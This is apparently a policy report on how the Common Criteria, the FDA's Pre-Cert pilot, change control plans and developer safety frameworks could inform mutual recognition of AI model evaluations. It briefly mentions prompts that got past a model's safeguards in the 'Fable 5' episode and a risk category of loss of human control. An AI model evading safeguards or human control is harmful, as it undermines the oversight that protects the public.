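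Until 2014, members recognized certificates up to level 4. *News and Events* (Common Criteria, 2025) reports that 26 governments ratified a narrower text on September 8, 2014. Members now recognize a certificate in full if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, which governments, developers and laboratories write together for one type of product. Such a profile can require checks up to level 4. For all other products, recognition stops at level 2. In both cases, recognition can also cover the developer's procedures for correcting flaws. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by the German certification body BSI, states that certificates from before the reform kept their status.

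The members wanted evaluation results to be comparable and reproducible at a reasonable cost. Suppose two laboratories each evaluate a different firewall at level 4, using a security target written by that firewall's developer. Both certificates show the same level, but the laboratories may have tested different functions in different ways. A shared profile sets what they test and how. At levels 1 and 2 the laboratories do less work, so their judgments are less likely to differ. Dag Ströman, who chaired the members' management committee, also said that differing national requirements could force a vendor to certify the same product several times.

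The reform took five years. The management committee agreed on its direction in September 2012, governments ratified the text two years later, and the transition period ended in September 2017. The first collaborative profiles appeared in February 2015 and covered drive encryption, network devices and firewalls, all technologies that engineers already understood well.

A smaller group of European states had a separate agreement, SOG-IS, under which they recognized higher assurance levels for products such as smart cards. These states had more shared practice to rely on than the more varied members of the worldwide arrangement, which recognized only lower levels.

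### Who issues certificates and who only accepts them

The arrangement has had 36 members since Cyprus joined in August 2025. Half of them issue certificates and half only accept them.

| Role | Members |
|---|---|
| Issue and accept certificates | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, United States |
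| Only accept certificates | Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Slovakia, Ukraine, United Kingdom |

Developers in the accepting states can get certificates abroad. The Finnish company Bittium, for example, had a secure phone evaluated and certified in Spain. An accepting state therefore doesn't need its own laboratories or certification body, which explains why countries as different as Ethiopia and Denmark have joined. A similar division between certifying and accepting states would suit AI, where qualified testers are scarce.

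Some states have stopped issuing certificates. The United Kingdom stopped in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating single products was becoming less relevant to overall security, that few British developers or buyers wanted certificates, and that running a national scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. New Zealand stopped in October 2021, after years of running a joint scheme with Australia to which it had contributed less. Singapore left the arrangement in 2015 because it could not staff its program properly. It returned as an accepting member in 2016 and began issuing certificates in 2019.

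A member government may refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national, international or EU law, in particular if the product is meant to protect classified information. The members also agreed that the arrangement is not legally binding, so a developer cannot sue to make a government honor a certificate.

### Patches and new versions

A certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory evaluated, so any patch produces software that the certificate does not cover. The members' technical committee, the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), has written rules to avoid a full evaluation after every change. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out the procedure:

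1. The developer tests the changed product, works out which parts of the original evidence the change affects, and records this in an impact analysis report.
2. It sends the report to the certification body that issued the original certificate. No other member's body can handle the request.
3. The certification body decides whether the change is minor or major.
4. If the change is minor, the body adds the new version to the product's listing and publishes a maintenance report. The old certificate then covers the new version too.
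5. If the change is major, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing old results where they still apply, and the body issues a new certificate.

New hardware underneath the product is usually a minor change if it lies outside the evaluated part and connects to that part in the same way as before. A change to the claimed security functions is major, and a series of minor changes can add up to a major one. A bug fix can be either, because its effects are hard to predict. CCDB concedes that there is no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones, so European certification bodies have written their own examples for particular products. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017), for instance, covers smart cards.

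Whether a change counts as minor depends on what the evaluators originally examined. At level 1 they did not examine the source code, so CCDB treats a change to the code as minor if the developer has run its usual tests. This is consistent, since the change leaves the original evidence intact. But a buyer may take "minor" to mean that the change can do little harm, which the classification does not establish.

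The procedure relies heavily on the developer, which analyzes and tests its own changes. In its rules, the CCDB assumes that certification bodies have "an appropriate level of trust in the developer". The developer shares the full impact analysis only with the certification body. Other governments see only the maintenance report, from which the developer may remove confidential technical details.

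Citrix Virtual Apps and Desktops, which lets employees use office software remotely, has two listed versions. sec-certs, a public database of certificates, gives October 26, 2020 as the certification date for version 1912, at level 2 with additional procedures for correcting flaws. Citrix numbers its versions by year and month, so 1912 dates from December 2019 and was about ten months old when it was certified. Alongside it, the database lists version 2203, with the date May 2022. The rules at the time allowed maintenance for up to two years after certification, so Citrix could still have added the new version to the old certificate if the certification body considered the changes minor. The shared certification date suggests that it did, because a re-evaluation would have led to a new certificate. A customer who installed a security fix in 2021 would have been running software that matched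 neither listed version exactly.

CCDB later relaxed the two-year limit. Developers can now apply for maintenance until the original certificate expires, according to CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), the Japanese translation of the current rules. Certificates normally last five years, after which members archive them.

### New attacks on an unchanged product

Maintenance covers changes to the product but not changes in what attackers can do. If someone discovers a new attack method, the certificate holder can ask for a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory repeats its search for weaknesses in the same version.

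A good re-assessment result extends the certificate's validity only if the holder publishes the report. After a bad result, a holder that publishes the report can keep the certificate until it expires, but buyers can see how much resistance to attack the product still has. If the holder keeps a bad result private, the certification body archives the certificate. These rules give holders a reason to publish, but re-assessment happens only if the holder asks for it, and a holder that expects a bad result may choose not to ask.

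### How members examine each other

A state that wants to issue certificates has to pass a shadow certification. Experts from other members follow its certification body through the evaluation of a product demanding enough to make the exercise meaningful. According to the published Common Criteria procedure, the experts report any faults to the members' executive subcommittee, and the candidate has six months to correct them. Once the subcommittee is satisfied, the management committee votes on whether to admit the candidate as an issuer.

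Becoming an issuer can take years. Poland joined as an accepting member in December 2018 and became an issuer in February 2023, and Qatar needed almost seven years. Issuers are reassessed from time to time. A member that does not correct serious faults can lose the right to issue recognized certificates, although the withdrawals by Singapore, the United Kingdom and New Zealand were all voluntary. Shortages of money and staff have limited the number of issuers more visibly than failed assessments have.

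The assessments examine how a certification body works but do not check most of its certificates. A recognizing state therefore has evidence that the body was competent when the experts visited, but must assume that it handled other products with the same care.

### Delay, cost and doubtful benefits

Critics have long complained that evaluations take too long. According to FCW's *GAO* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies often could not get certified versions of the products they needed, or could get only older ones. Daniel Kent, a director at the network equipment maker Cisco, told FCW that certification and accreditation commonly took 10 to 18 months and should ideally take no more than six. Kent's figures are 20 years old and come from a vendor, so they are a weak guide to current evaluation times.

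The Bittium phone shows that certified software can be old and far from what most people are using. According to sec-certs, the phone's evaluation ended on March 21, 2019, and covered one exact build with a secure operating system derived from Android 5.1.1, which Google had released in 2015. Bittium had modified the system and may have added later security fixes, so the age of the original Android version does not prove that the phone was insecure.

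The audit office also criticized the American certification body for offering no measurements or other evidence that the Common Criteria made products more secure. This objection is more serious than delay, because a faster evaluation would be of little use if it didn't improve security. The British decision of 2019 reflected a similar view, since the National Cyber Security Centre thought good system design and a quick response to threats mattered more than certificates for single products.

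Cisco's *CC Embrace Reform Extend* nevertheless argued for keeping the system. It points out that the Common Criteria were the only internationally recognized scheme for certifying the security of hardware and software, and that one evaluation gave a vendor access to 26 countries. That is a good argument about trade costs, but it does not show whether certified products are safer. The 2014 reform partly addressed both complaints, since shared profiles can make tests more relevant and spare vendors some repetition.

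Buyers also have to choose between the certified version and the patched one. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, tells government bodies that an evaluation's assurance applies as of the date of its results, and that they should treat patching as part of managing risk. For high-assurance products, they may install a patch only when GCSB specifically directs them to. New Zealand thus accepts foreign findings about products but decides for itself on updates to its most sensitive systems.

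A newer approach is to evaluate how the developer makes patches. ISO/IEC (2023) published an extension to the Common Criteria under which the laboratory examines the developer's patch management during the first evaluation but does not have to test the final patched product. This saves time, but the buyer relies on the developer to have followed its procedures for each patch, so the certificate partly covers the developer's process.

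### The European scheme and the promised agreement with the United States

The European Union's scheme based on the Common Criteria, the EUCC, has applied since February 27, 2025. It replaces member states' national schemes for the products it covers. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on how capable an attacker the laboratory assumed when it searched for weaknesses. Developers may not certify their own products. Certification bodies that issue certificates at the high level must undergo peer assessment.

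EU law obliges every member state to recognize an EUCC certificate, including one at the high level. EU states can therefore rely on each other for evaluations that go well beyond level 2, where recognition under the worldwide arrangement usually stops. They share legislation, supervision and a court that can settle disputes, none of which the 36 members of the worldwide arrangement have in common.

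In August 2025, the EU and the United States committed to negotiating an agreement on mutual recognition in cybersecurity as part of a trade framework. In June 2026, DIGITALEUROPE's *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) was still urging both sides to launch a work program. The industry association proposes starting with a few product types. Each side would accept test results from the other's testing bodies for agreed requirements. A trial could build on an existing 1998 agreement and the EU's rules for radio equipment.

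The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* suggests building a transatlantic working group on frontier AI around the promised agreement. The group could settle disputes over access to models. Such a group might be useful, but the agreement that DIGITALEUROPE describes would cover ordinary products such as connected devices. The bodies that test those products might not be able to tell whether a model helps somebody plan a cyberattack.

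### Applying the arrangement to AI models

An AI agreement could tie each finding to one version of a model and borrow shadow certification, in which foreign experts with security clearances follow a testing institute through a whole evaluation. Governments could also keep the arrangement's distinction between changes to a product and new attacks on an unchanged one.

In the Fable 5 episode of June 2026, the US imposed an export restriction after a demonstration that certain prompts could get past the model's safeguards, according to the German Marshall Fund. The model had not changed, so the Common Criteria rules would have called for a re-assessment. Anthropic then added filters to block the attack, a change that would have required an impact analysis. Anthropic also found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, and a good re-assessment of weapons uplift would include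 such a comparison. But the episode took less than three weeks, a small fraction of the time Kent considered normal for a single certification.

Governments would also have to write the security target themselves, or at least a binding profile for it, because a developer that chose its own claims could have its model tested for help with hacking and leave out biology. The profile would have to specify the tasks, the agent software, the number of attempts and the result that counts as serious. Agreeing on these details could take a long time, since the Common Criteria members needed years to agree on profiles for much simpler products.

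Impact analysis would be the hardest part to transfer. An engineer who changes one component of a firewall can often show which other components it affects, and the laboratory can reuse its results for the rest. Further training can change a model's weights throughout, and nobody can reliably work out from the changed weights which abilities have stayed the same, so the developer would have to run the tests again. Filters, user checks and tools are separate components, so conventional impact analysis could work better for them, though testers would still have to check how they behave with the model. A five-year certificate would make little sense for either the model or these components.

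The exception for classified information would matter much more for AI than it does for firewalls. Members can refuse to recognize a certificate when the product will be used to protect state secrets, but most commercial sales don't involve state secrets. With weapons risk, the tests and results may be secret, and national security is the reason for testing. If an AI agreement copied the exception without narrowing it, a government could refuse to recognize almost any finding the agreement was meant to cover.

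## Certifying the developer instead of the product: the US medical software pilot

Under the Common Criteria, a certification body must check each new version of a product, if only to confirm that the changes are minor. From 2017 to 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tested whether it could review medical software more lightly if the developer had proven good practices. In this pilot, called Software Precertification or Pre-Cert, FDA staff examined companies as well as products. If the program had become permanent, a company that passed would have held a form of process certificate.

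The FDA usually evaluates a device at one point and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to submit a new application. Congress created this framework in 1976, mainly with hardware in mind. Software developers update their products much more often, partly to fix faults, so a slow review can delay repairs as well as new features.

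### How precertification would have worked

FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines the program's four stages. The FDA would appraise a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence". If the company passed, the FDA would decide whether each of its products needed review before release. If a product did, the FDA would streamline the review. After release, the company would monitor the product's performance in real use so that the FDA could verify that it remained safe and effective.

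The FDA's final report on the pilot, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), lists three assumptions behind this design. The first is that companies that consistently follow good development processes produce safe and effective software. The second is that some of the information in a product application describes the company's general processes, so it is the same for every product. The third is that continuous oversight of those processes can work better than reviewing the same information again with each application. The pilot could do little to confirm the first assumption, because the FDA did not compare the safety records of products from highly rated and poorly rated companies.

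An appraisal covered 12 elements, including leadership, staff, risk management, testing, control of changes and outsourced work. FDA staff visited companies and also held remote sessions, which went into less depth but were still useful. They paid particular attention to key performance indicators, the measurements a company uses to track its own work. The agency collected 250 indicators and metrics from the pilot, a public workshop and the literature, and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a faulty update).

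The FDA also noticed that companies used such data differently. Some could show that they had followed their written procedures. More mature companies could point to specific occasions when they had improved a process or product because of an indicator. The agency found that indicators tracked over time were more informative than the procedures alone. Similarly, for AI developers' safety frameworks, a record of what a company did after a bad test result is probably better evidence than its written promise to act on one.

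### Nine companies and very few products

Only nine companies took part. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or organizations, and the FDA stayed below that number. Its final report does not attribute any observation to a particular company, partly because some of the information was confidential. A foreign regulator could therefore learn from the report how to run an appraisal, but not which companies had done well.

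The FDA tested the approach in two ways. In retrospective tests, its staff took applications the agency had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. In prospective tests, companies volunteered new products for normal review, and the FDA compared the outcome with that of a "mock" application, which combined the appraisal with a streamlined review. The mock applications did not affect whether a product reached the market.

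In the retrospective tests, reviewers could work with either a brief statement that the company was precertified, provided nobody expected them to re-examine the appraisal, or a full report that they examined in depth. Summaries of intermediate length worked worst and "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. Officials in a recognizing state usually would not have seen one either. They could accept a foreign process certificate on trust or study the full file, which would save them much less work, but a diplomatic summary of a few pages might not help them.

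The prospective tests had too few products, because the FDA ran them only through the De Novo pathway, its route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, and the nine companies had few products that qualified. Using De Novo had another drawback, because the requirements the FDA sets when it authorizes a device this way, called special controls, also apply to later devices that are substantially equivalent. Special controls written for a precertified company would therefore have applied to similar products from companies that the FDA had never appraised.

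Comparing companies was difficult too. The law did not allow the FDA to demand extra information for the pilot. The companies volunteered a lot, but in different forms, and the agency struggled to develop a consistent, repeatable method from it. The FDA had also started without fixed criteria to avoid constraining the design too early, so the first appraisals were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. For routine use, it recommends defining the criteria in advance, collecting data in a standard format and training dedicated teams. It says accredited outside organizations could also help.

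Even a better appraisal would not have replaced product review. The FDA concluded that it needed further work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. For moderate-risk devices as a whole, appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity, and the agency considered product-specific reviews particularly valuable for high-risk and novel devices. A frontier model is novel almost by definition, and it is also high-risk if it might provide weapons uplift. By this reasoning, a process certificate could shorten the review of a model's paperwork, but the model would still need to be tested.

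### The dispute over legal authority

The pilot also drew legal objections. A medical technology group argued that the FDA should need Congress's approval before launching the program, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program*. In October 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith asked the agency which laws it was relying on and whether it would need new powers to precertify companies outside a pilot. The senators noted that the program aimed to reduce or even eliminate review before release and to rely instead on development standards and data from products already in use, MedTech Dive reported. An FDA spokesperson responded that the agency remained committed to oversight that ensures safe and effective products.

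The FDA sent the senators a detailed answer in June 2019. It also tied the pilot to the De Novo pathway, which gave the pilot a basis in existing law. Medtech Insight's opinion article *Digital Health Precertification* attributes this decision to the senators' letter and argues that the decision diluted the pilot.

In October 2019 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2019) announced that the senators still doubted whether the program could adequately protect the public and whether the FDA had the authority to run even the pilot. They also questioned De Novo as a legal basis. According to Health Data Management's *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program*, they pointed out that companies had to share quarterly performance analyses, but that the FDA did not intend to collect the underlying raw data. This is a serious weakness in any system that relies on self-assessment,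 because a regulator that sees only the analysis cannot tell whether the company left out unfavorable cases.

In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and conceded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* recounts that at least one expert who had warned the agency about this early on felt vindicated. The FDA still wanted a new system for fast-changing software, which would require legislation. It suggested that this system could supplement the existing pathways instead of replacing them. The senators were right about the legal authority, and the FDA's findings on the limits of appraisals partly support their concern about safety. But the pilot was too small to establish how well precertification would work if the FDA had the necessary legal authority.

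### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022, three months after the final report, Congress wrote a narrower tool into law, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA had proposed it in 2019 for medical devices that use AI. In the plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

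FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes, all of which the manufacturer can test.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. It includes the results that the new version must achieve.
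3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A change must keep the device within its intended use. If the new version fails its tests or the manufacturer can't follow the protocol, the manufacturer can't release the change under the plan and will probably need a new application. A manufacturer that departs from the plan and sells the device generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The agency has also said it will consider plans that let software update itself, and it advises manufacturers to set clear limits on such updates.

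The plan combines elements of a model finding and a process certificate. The FDA examines one product and the procedure for changing it, and makes no general judgment about the manufacturer. The manufacturer still assesses its own updates, but with methods and pass marks that the FDA has already approved.

### An update to a lung-scan program

Fibresolve, a program made by the American company IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorized it in 2024, together with a plan for future changes. The first version analyzed only CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under the plan that added a second AI model, which also takes into account the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of this information is missing,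 the program falls back on the first version.

The protocol required the new version to meet the statistical targets set for the original device, which included identifying more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly ruling it out in more than 80% of the others. The new version also had to be "non-inferior" to the old one, meaning the developers had to show, with the usual statistical confidence, that any loss of accuracy was smaller than ten percentage points.

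The researchers ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected the disease in 44.6% of those 83 patients and the old one in 41.0%, a net gain of three patients. Among the patients without the disease, the new version correctly ruled it out in 88.0% and the old one in 86.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the detection rate ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1. The update therefore passed easily, although the researchers could not show that it was better.

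This was an efficient way to check an update because nobody had to recruit new patients. But the company had already used the same 300 patients to validate the first version. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, acknowledge that their study is not a new independent validation. If a developer used the same patients for every update, it might gradually favor changes that happen to work well on those patients.

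### Uptake and international principles

Few manufacturers have used change plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. Of these plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. The researchers suspect that manufacturers face unidentified barriers to using the plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 17%, but it covers a smaller set.

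The FDA's guidance, reissued in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, keeps the same three parts. The agency's priorities for 2026 include finalizing separate guidance on change plans for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, agreed on five principles for change plans. According to MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023), a plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based and transparent, and should take account of the product's whole life. "Bounded" means that changes stay within the original purpose and that the manufacturer can detect and undo a change that fails. The risk principle covers both individual changes and their cumulative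 effect.

The three regulators encourage harmonization but note that each jurisdiction may implement the plans differently. The principles do not oblige Canada or Britain to accept a plan that the FDA has approved, nor do they provide for peer assessment of the officials who review plans. The principles could make a later recognition agreement easier, because the three regulators already use the same basic definition of a plan.

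The European Union is moving in a similar direction. Under its AI Act, a provider does not need a new assessment for changes it defined in the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. This could cause trouble between states, since one regulator might accept a definition that another finds too vague.

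### A change plan for an AI model

A certifying state could approve a similar plan for a frontier model, and a recognizing state could accept that plan along with the original model finding. The table compares the Fibresolve update with what such a plan might contain.

| Part of the plan | Fibresolve | Possible equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | First version, which uses only scans | One dated version, with its tools and safeguards |
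| Planned change | Add age, sex and lung capacity | Retrain on more programming data, connect a new tool or replace a filter |
| Test | Run both versions on the same 300 patients | Run both versions on the same private hacking and biology tasks, with safeguards on and off |
| Result that blocks the change | Failure to meet the original targets or to rule out a ten-point loss | Failure to rule out weapons uplift above an agreed limit, or weaker safeguards |
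| Fallback | First version, if patient information is missing | Previous version, if a problem appears after release |

A medical update fails if it might make the device too much worse, whereas an AI update would fail if it might make the model too good at dangerous tasks. IMVARIA had to rule out a large loss of performance, so a small, inconclusive study would have counted against it. If an AI plan blocked an update only when testers had proved a dangerous increase, such a study would count in the developer's favor. It would be safer for governments to require the developer to prove that the increase is below the limit. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices would not have met that standard if the limit had been a doubling of success.

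The plan should also specify which version testers compare each update with. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of a patient monitor compares its retrained model with the original device, so small losses in performance cannot accumulate unnoticed over many updates. The same rule would stop an AI developer from passing a long series of updates that each add a little weapons uplift.

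That example also shows the main difficulty. The monitor sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and the approved plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer would need to submit a new application to the FDA, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

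An AI developer could be in a similar position if it retrained a model to write better software and the model also became better at breaking into computers. But while the medical manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability and so has a reason to report it, an AI developer has no commercial reason to advertise help with weapons. The developer might not even notice the ability if its plan called for testing only the intended improvement, and users could still exploit it.

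Change plans work best for products with a narrow purpose. The Congressional Research Service found in June 2026 that the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI devices but did not appear to have authorized any based on generative AI. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* cautions that, even in medicine, plans cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate, and that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative AI. A frontier model has no single intended use to limit its updates, and its developer may not know in advance which abilities further training will produce.

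An AI plan could partly address this problem by requiring a broad set of weapons-related tests after every retraining, whatever its purpose. Any unexpected rise in scores would suspend the plan and trigger a full assessment by the certifying state. Such tests would probably catch a large improvement in a familiar skill, like the jump in hacking ability between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but they would be less reliable for a kind of misuse that no tester had thought of. Governments could also limit plans to changes in filters, tools and modest retraining, and require a new model finding for every new base model. That would be safer but would save less work, because new base models most need the scarce testers.

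Monitoring after release would offer less protection than it does in medicine, and even there it has gaps. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in an AI device's performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. With weapons, the first clear sign of a mistake might be an attack. The developer could return to an earlier version if it ran the model on its own servers, but it could not recall published weights.

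A recognizing state would also need to know what happens to a developer that breaks its plan. American manufacturers test their own updates knowing that the FDA can take them to court. The British and American AI institutes have no comparable power, so following a change plan approved by either would currently be voluntary.

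## AI developers' own safety frameworks under European and US state rules

In the Pre-Cert pilot, FDA staff studied companies' written procedures and their records of following them. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer's safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for, when it tests, which safeguards it adds as models become more dangerous, and when it holds a model back. A state that wanted to issue process certificates to AI developers would probably start from these frameworks. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since made rules about them, but none of these rules creates a certificate that another state could accept.

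### Thresholds, tests and release decisions

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of developer safety frameworks in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for stopping a release, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. A foreign government would therefore learn little just from knowing that a developer has a framework.

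A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer considers stronger safeguards necessary. Most of these companies have thresholds for biological or chemical weapons, often one for helping people with little training and another for helping experts. The table shows three examples from the versions METR compared.

| Developer | Help to less skilled people | Help to experts |
|---|---|---|
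| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state program that has expert teams |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help with creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the laboratory work without people when connected to equipment |
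| Microsoft ("high" level) | Meaningfully helps a moderately skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon | Meaningfully helps an expert to develop and deliver a new kind of weapon |

Developers measure added help from different starting points, although their thresholds look alike. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Meta considers whether AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. A new model that helps novices a great deal could cross OpenAI's threshold but stay below Meta's if an older model that anyone can download also helps them a great deal. A state that recognized both companies' procedures would accept two definitions of weapons uplift.

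Hacking thresholds can be more precise than biological ones. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, sets one at the point where a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must be able to protect its weights from most thieves. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR offers the example only as an illustration and does not believe it reduces risk to an acceptable level. Another laboratory could check whether a model had crossed this threshold by running the same challenges. "Significant" help with a biological weapon is harder to check because laboratories could disagree about what counts as significant.

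Under the example's test schedule, the developer runs quick tests whenever the effective computing power used in training doubles, after each later stage of training, and before it gives the model new tools or uses it for important internal work. It does a full assessment before release and repeats it at least every six months for its most capable model. Each time, staff compare the results with the thresholds, check whether the safeguards are strong enough, allow for error and decide whether to go ahead. The company itself collects the data, reaches the finding and makes the release decision.

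### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The law is vague about how to do this, so a voluntary code supplies the details. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its rules on safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Following the Code does not prove compliance with the law, so the European Commission's AI Office can still disagree with a developer's conclusions.

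Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers of danger, including at least one that its models have not reached. It describes the safeguards that each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It also adds a safety margin, since testers may have missed an ability and users may get past the safeguards. It may release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

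The developer chooses the tiers and defines "acceptable", but must justify both. Two companies could therefore follow the Code and make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. A recognition agreement covering developers' procedures would need common tiers, at least for weapons.

Signatories must finalize their framework at least two weeks before a release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. They review it at least once a year, and earlier if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it. The review covers whether the procedures are good enough and whether staff have followed them. An inspector certifying the developer would have to examine the same two things.

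#### The model report

For each model, the developer also sends the AI Office a report. The report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions this reasoning would fail. It gives the relevant test results, describes how testers drew out the model's abilities, and compares the risk with and without safeguards. For each relevant test, it includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs.

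Random selection prevents the developer from showing only reassuring samples. Five samples cannot confirm a score, but the AI Office may ask for more. The FDA, by contrast, did not plan to collect raw data from precertified companies.

The Code entitles the AI Office to a complete report, but two exceptions weaken this requirement. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before European officials see its test results. A developer may also redact whatever its own country's national security laws require. An American company might have to remove results from the classified hacking benchmark, which would leave the AI Office knowing less about the model than American officials do.

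#### Updates and similarly safe models

The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. More training, new tools or more computing power per answer can be grounds for an update. An incident with a similar model or a better testing method can also be grounds, even if the model has not changed. If the developer deliberately changes a model enough to require an update, it must finish a new assessment before it offers the changed version. It also sends an updated report on its most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

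These rules cover both changes to a product and new attacks on an unchanged one, which the Common Criteria treat separately. Under the Code, the developer judges whether a change is minor, whereas under the Common Criteria a certification body confirms that it is. The AI Office also does not approve changes and pass marks in advance, as the FDA does in its change plans.

The relief for similarly safe models lets a developer reuse part of an earlier assessment. Suppose it has fully assessed a large model and now wants to release a smaller version. To treat the small model as similarly safe with regard to biological weapons, it must meet three conditions:

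1. It foresees no materially different way in which the small model could cause harm.
2. The small model scores no higher on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. It knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

If so, it does not need outside evaluators for that risk. It decides this separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for biology but not for hacking. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably would not have qualified for hacking, because it succeeded much more often than its predecessor on some of the British tasks.

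This sensibly reserves scarce testers for new abilities, but it has weaknesses. Models on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the safe reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, provided the developer knows them well and has no reason to consider them unsafe. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Samwald and colleagues also do not explicitly require comparison with the original model in a series, so small increases could add up.

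#### Outside evaluators

Unless a model is similarly safe, independent evaluators must test it in addition to the developer's own staff. These evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The developer gives them access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. This is a useful benchmark for the "limited period of access" that the British and American institutes had in 2024.

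A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a great deal for biological weapons, because few evaluators have the necessary knowledge, security and testing experience. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) reports that industry thought the duty to use outside evaluators went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

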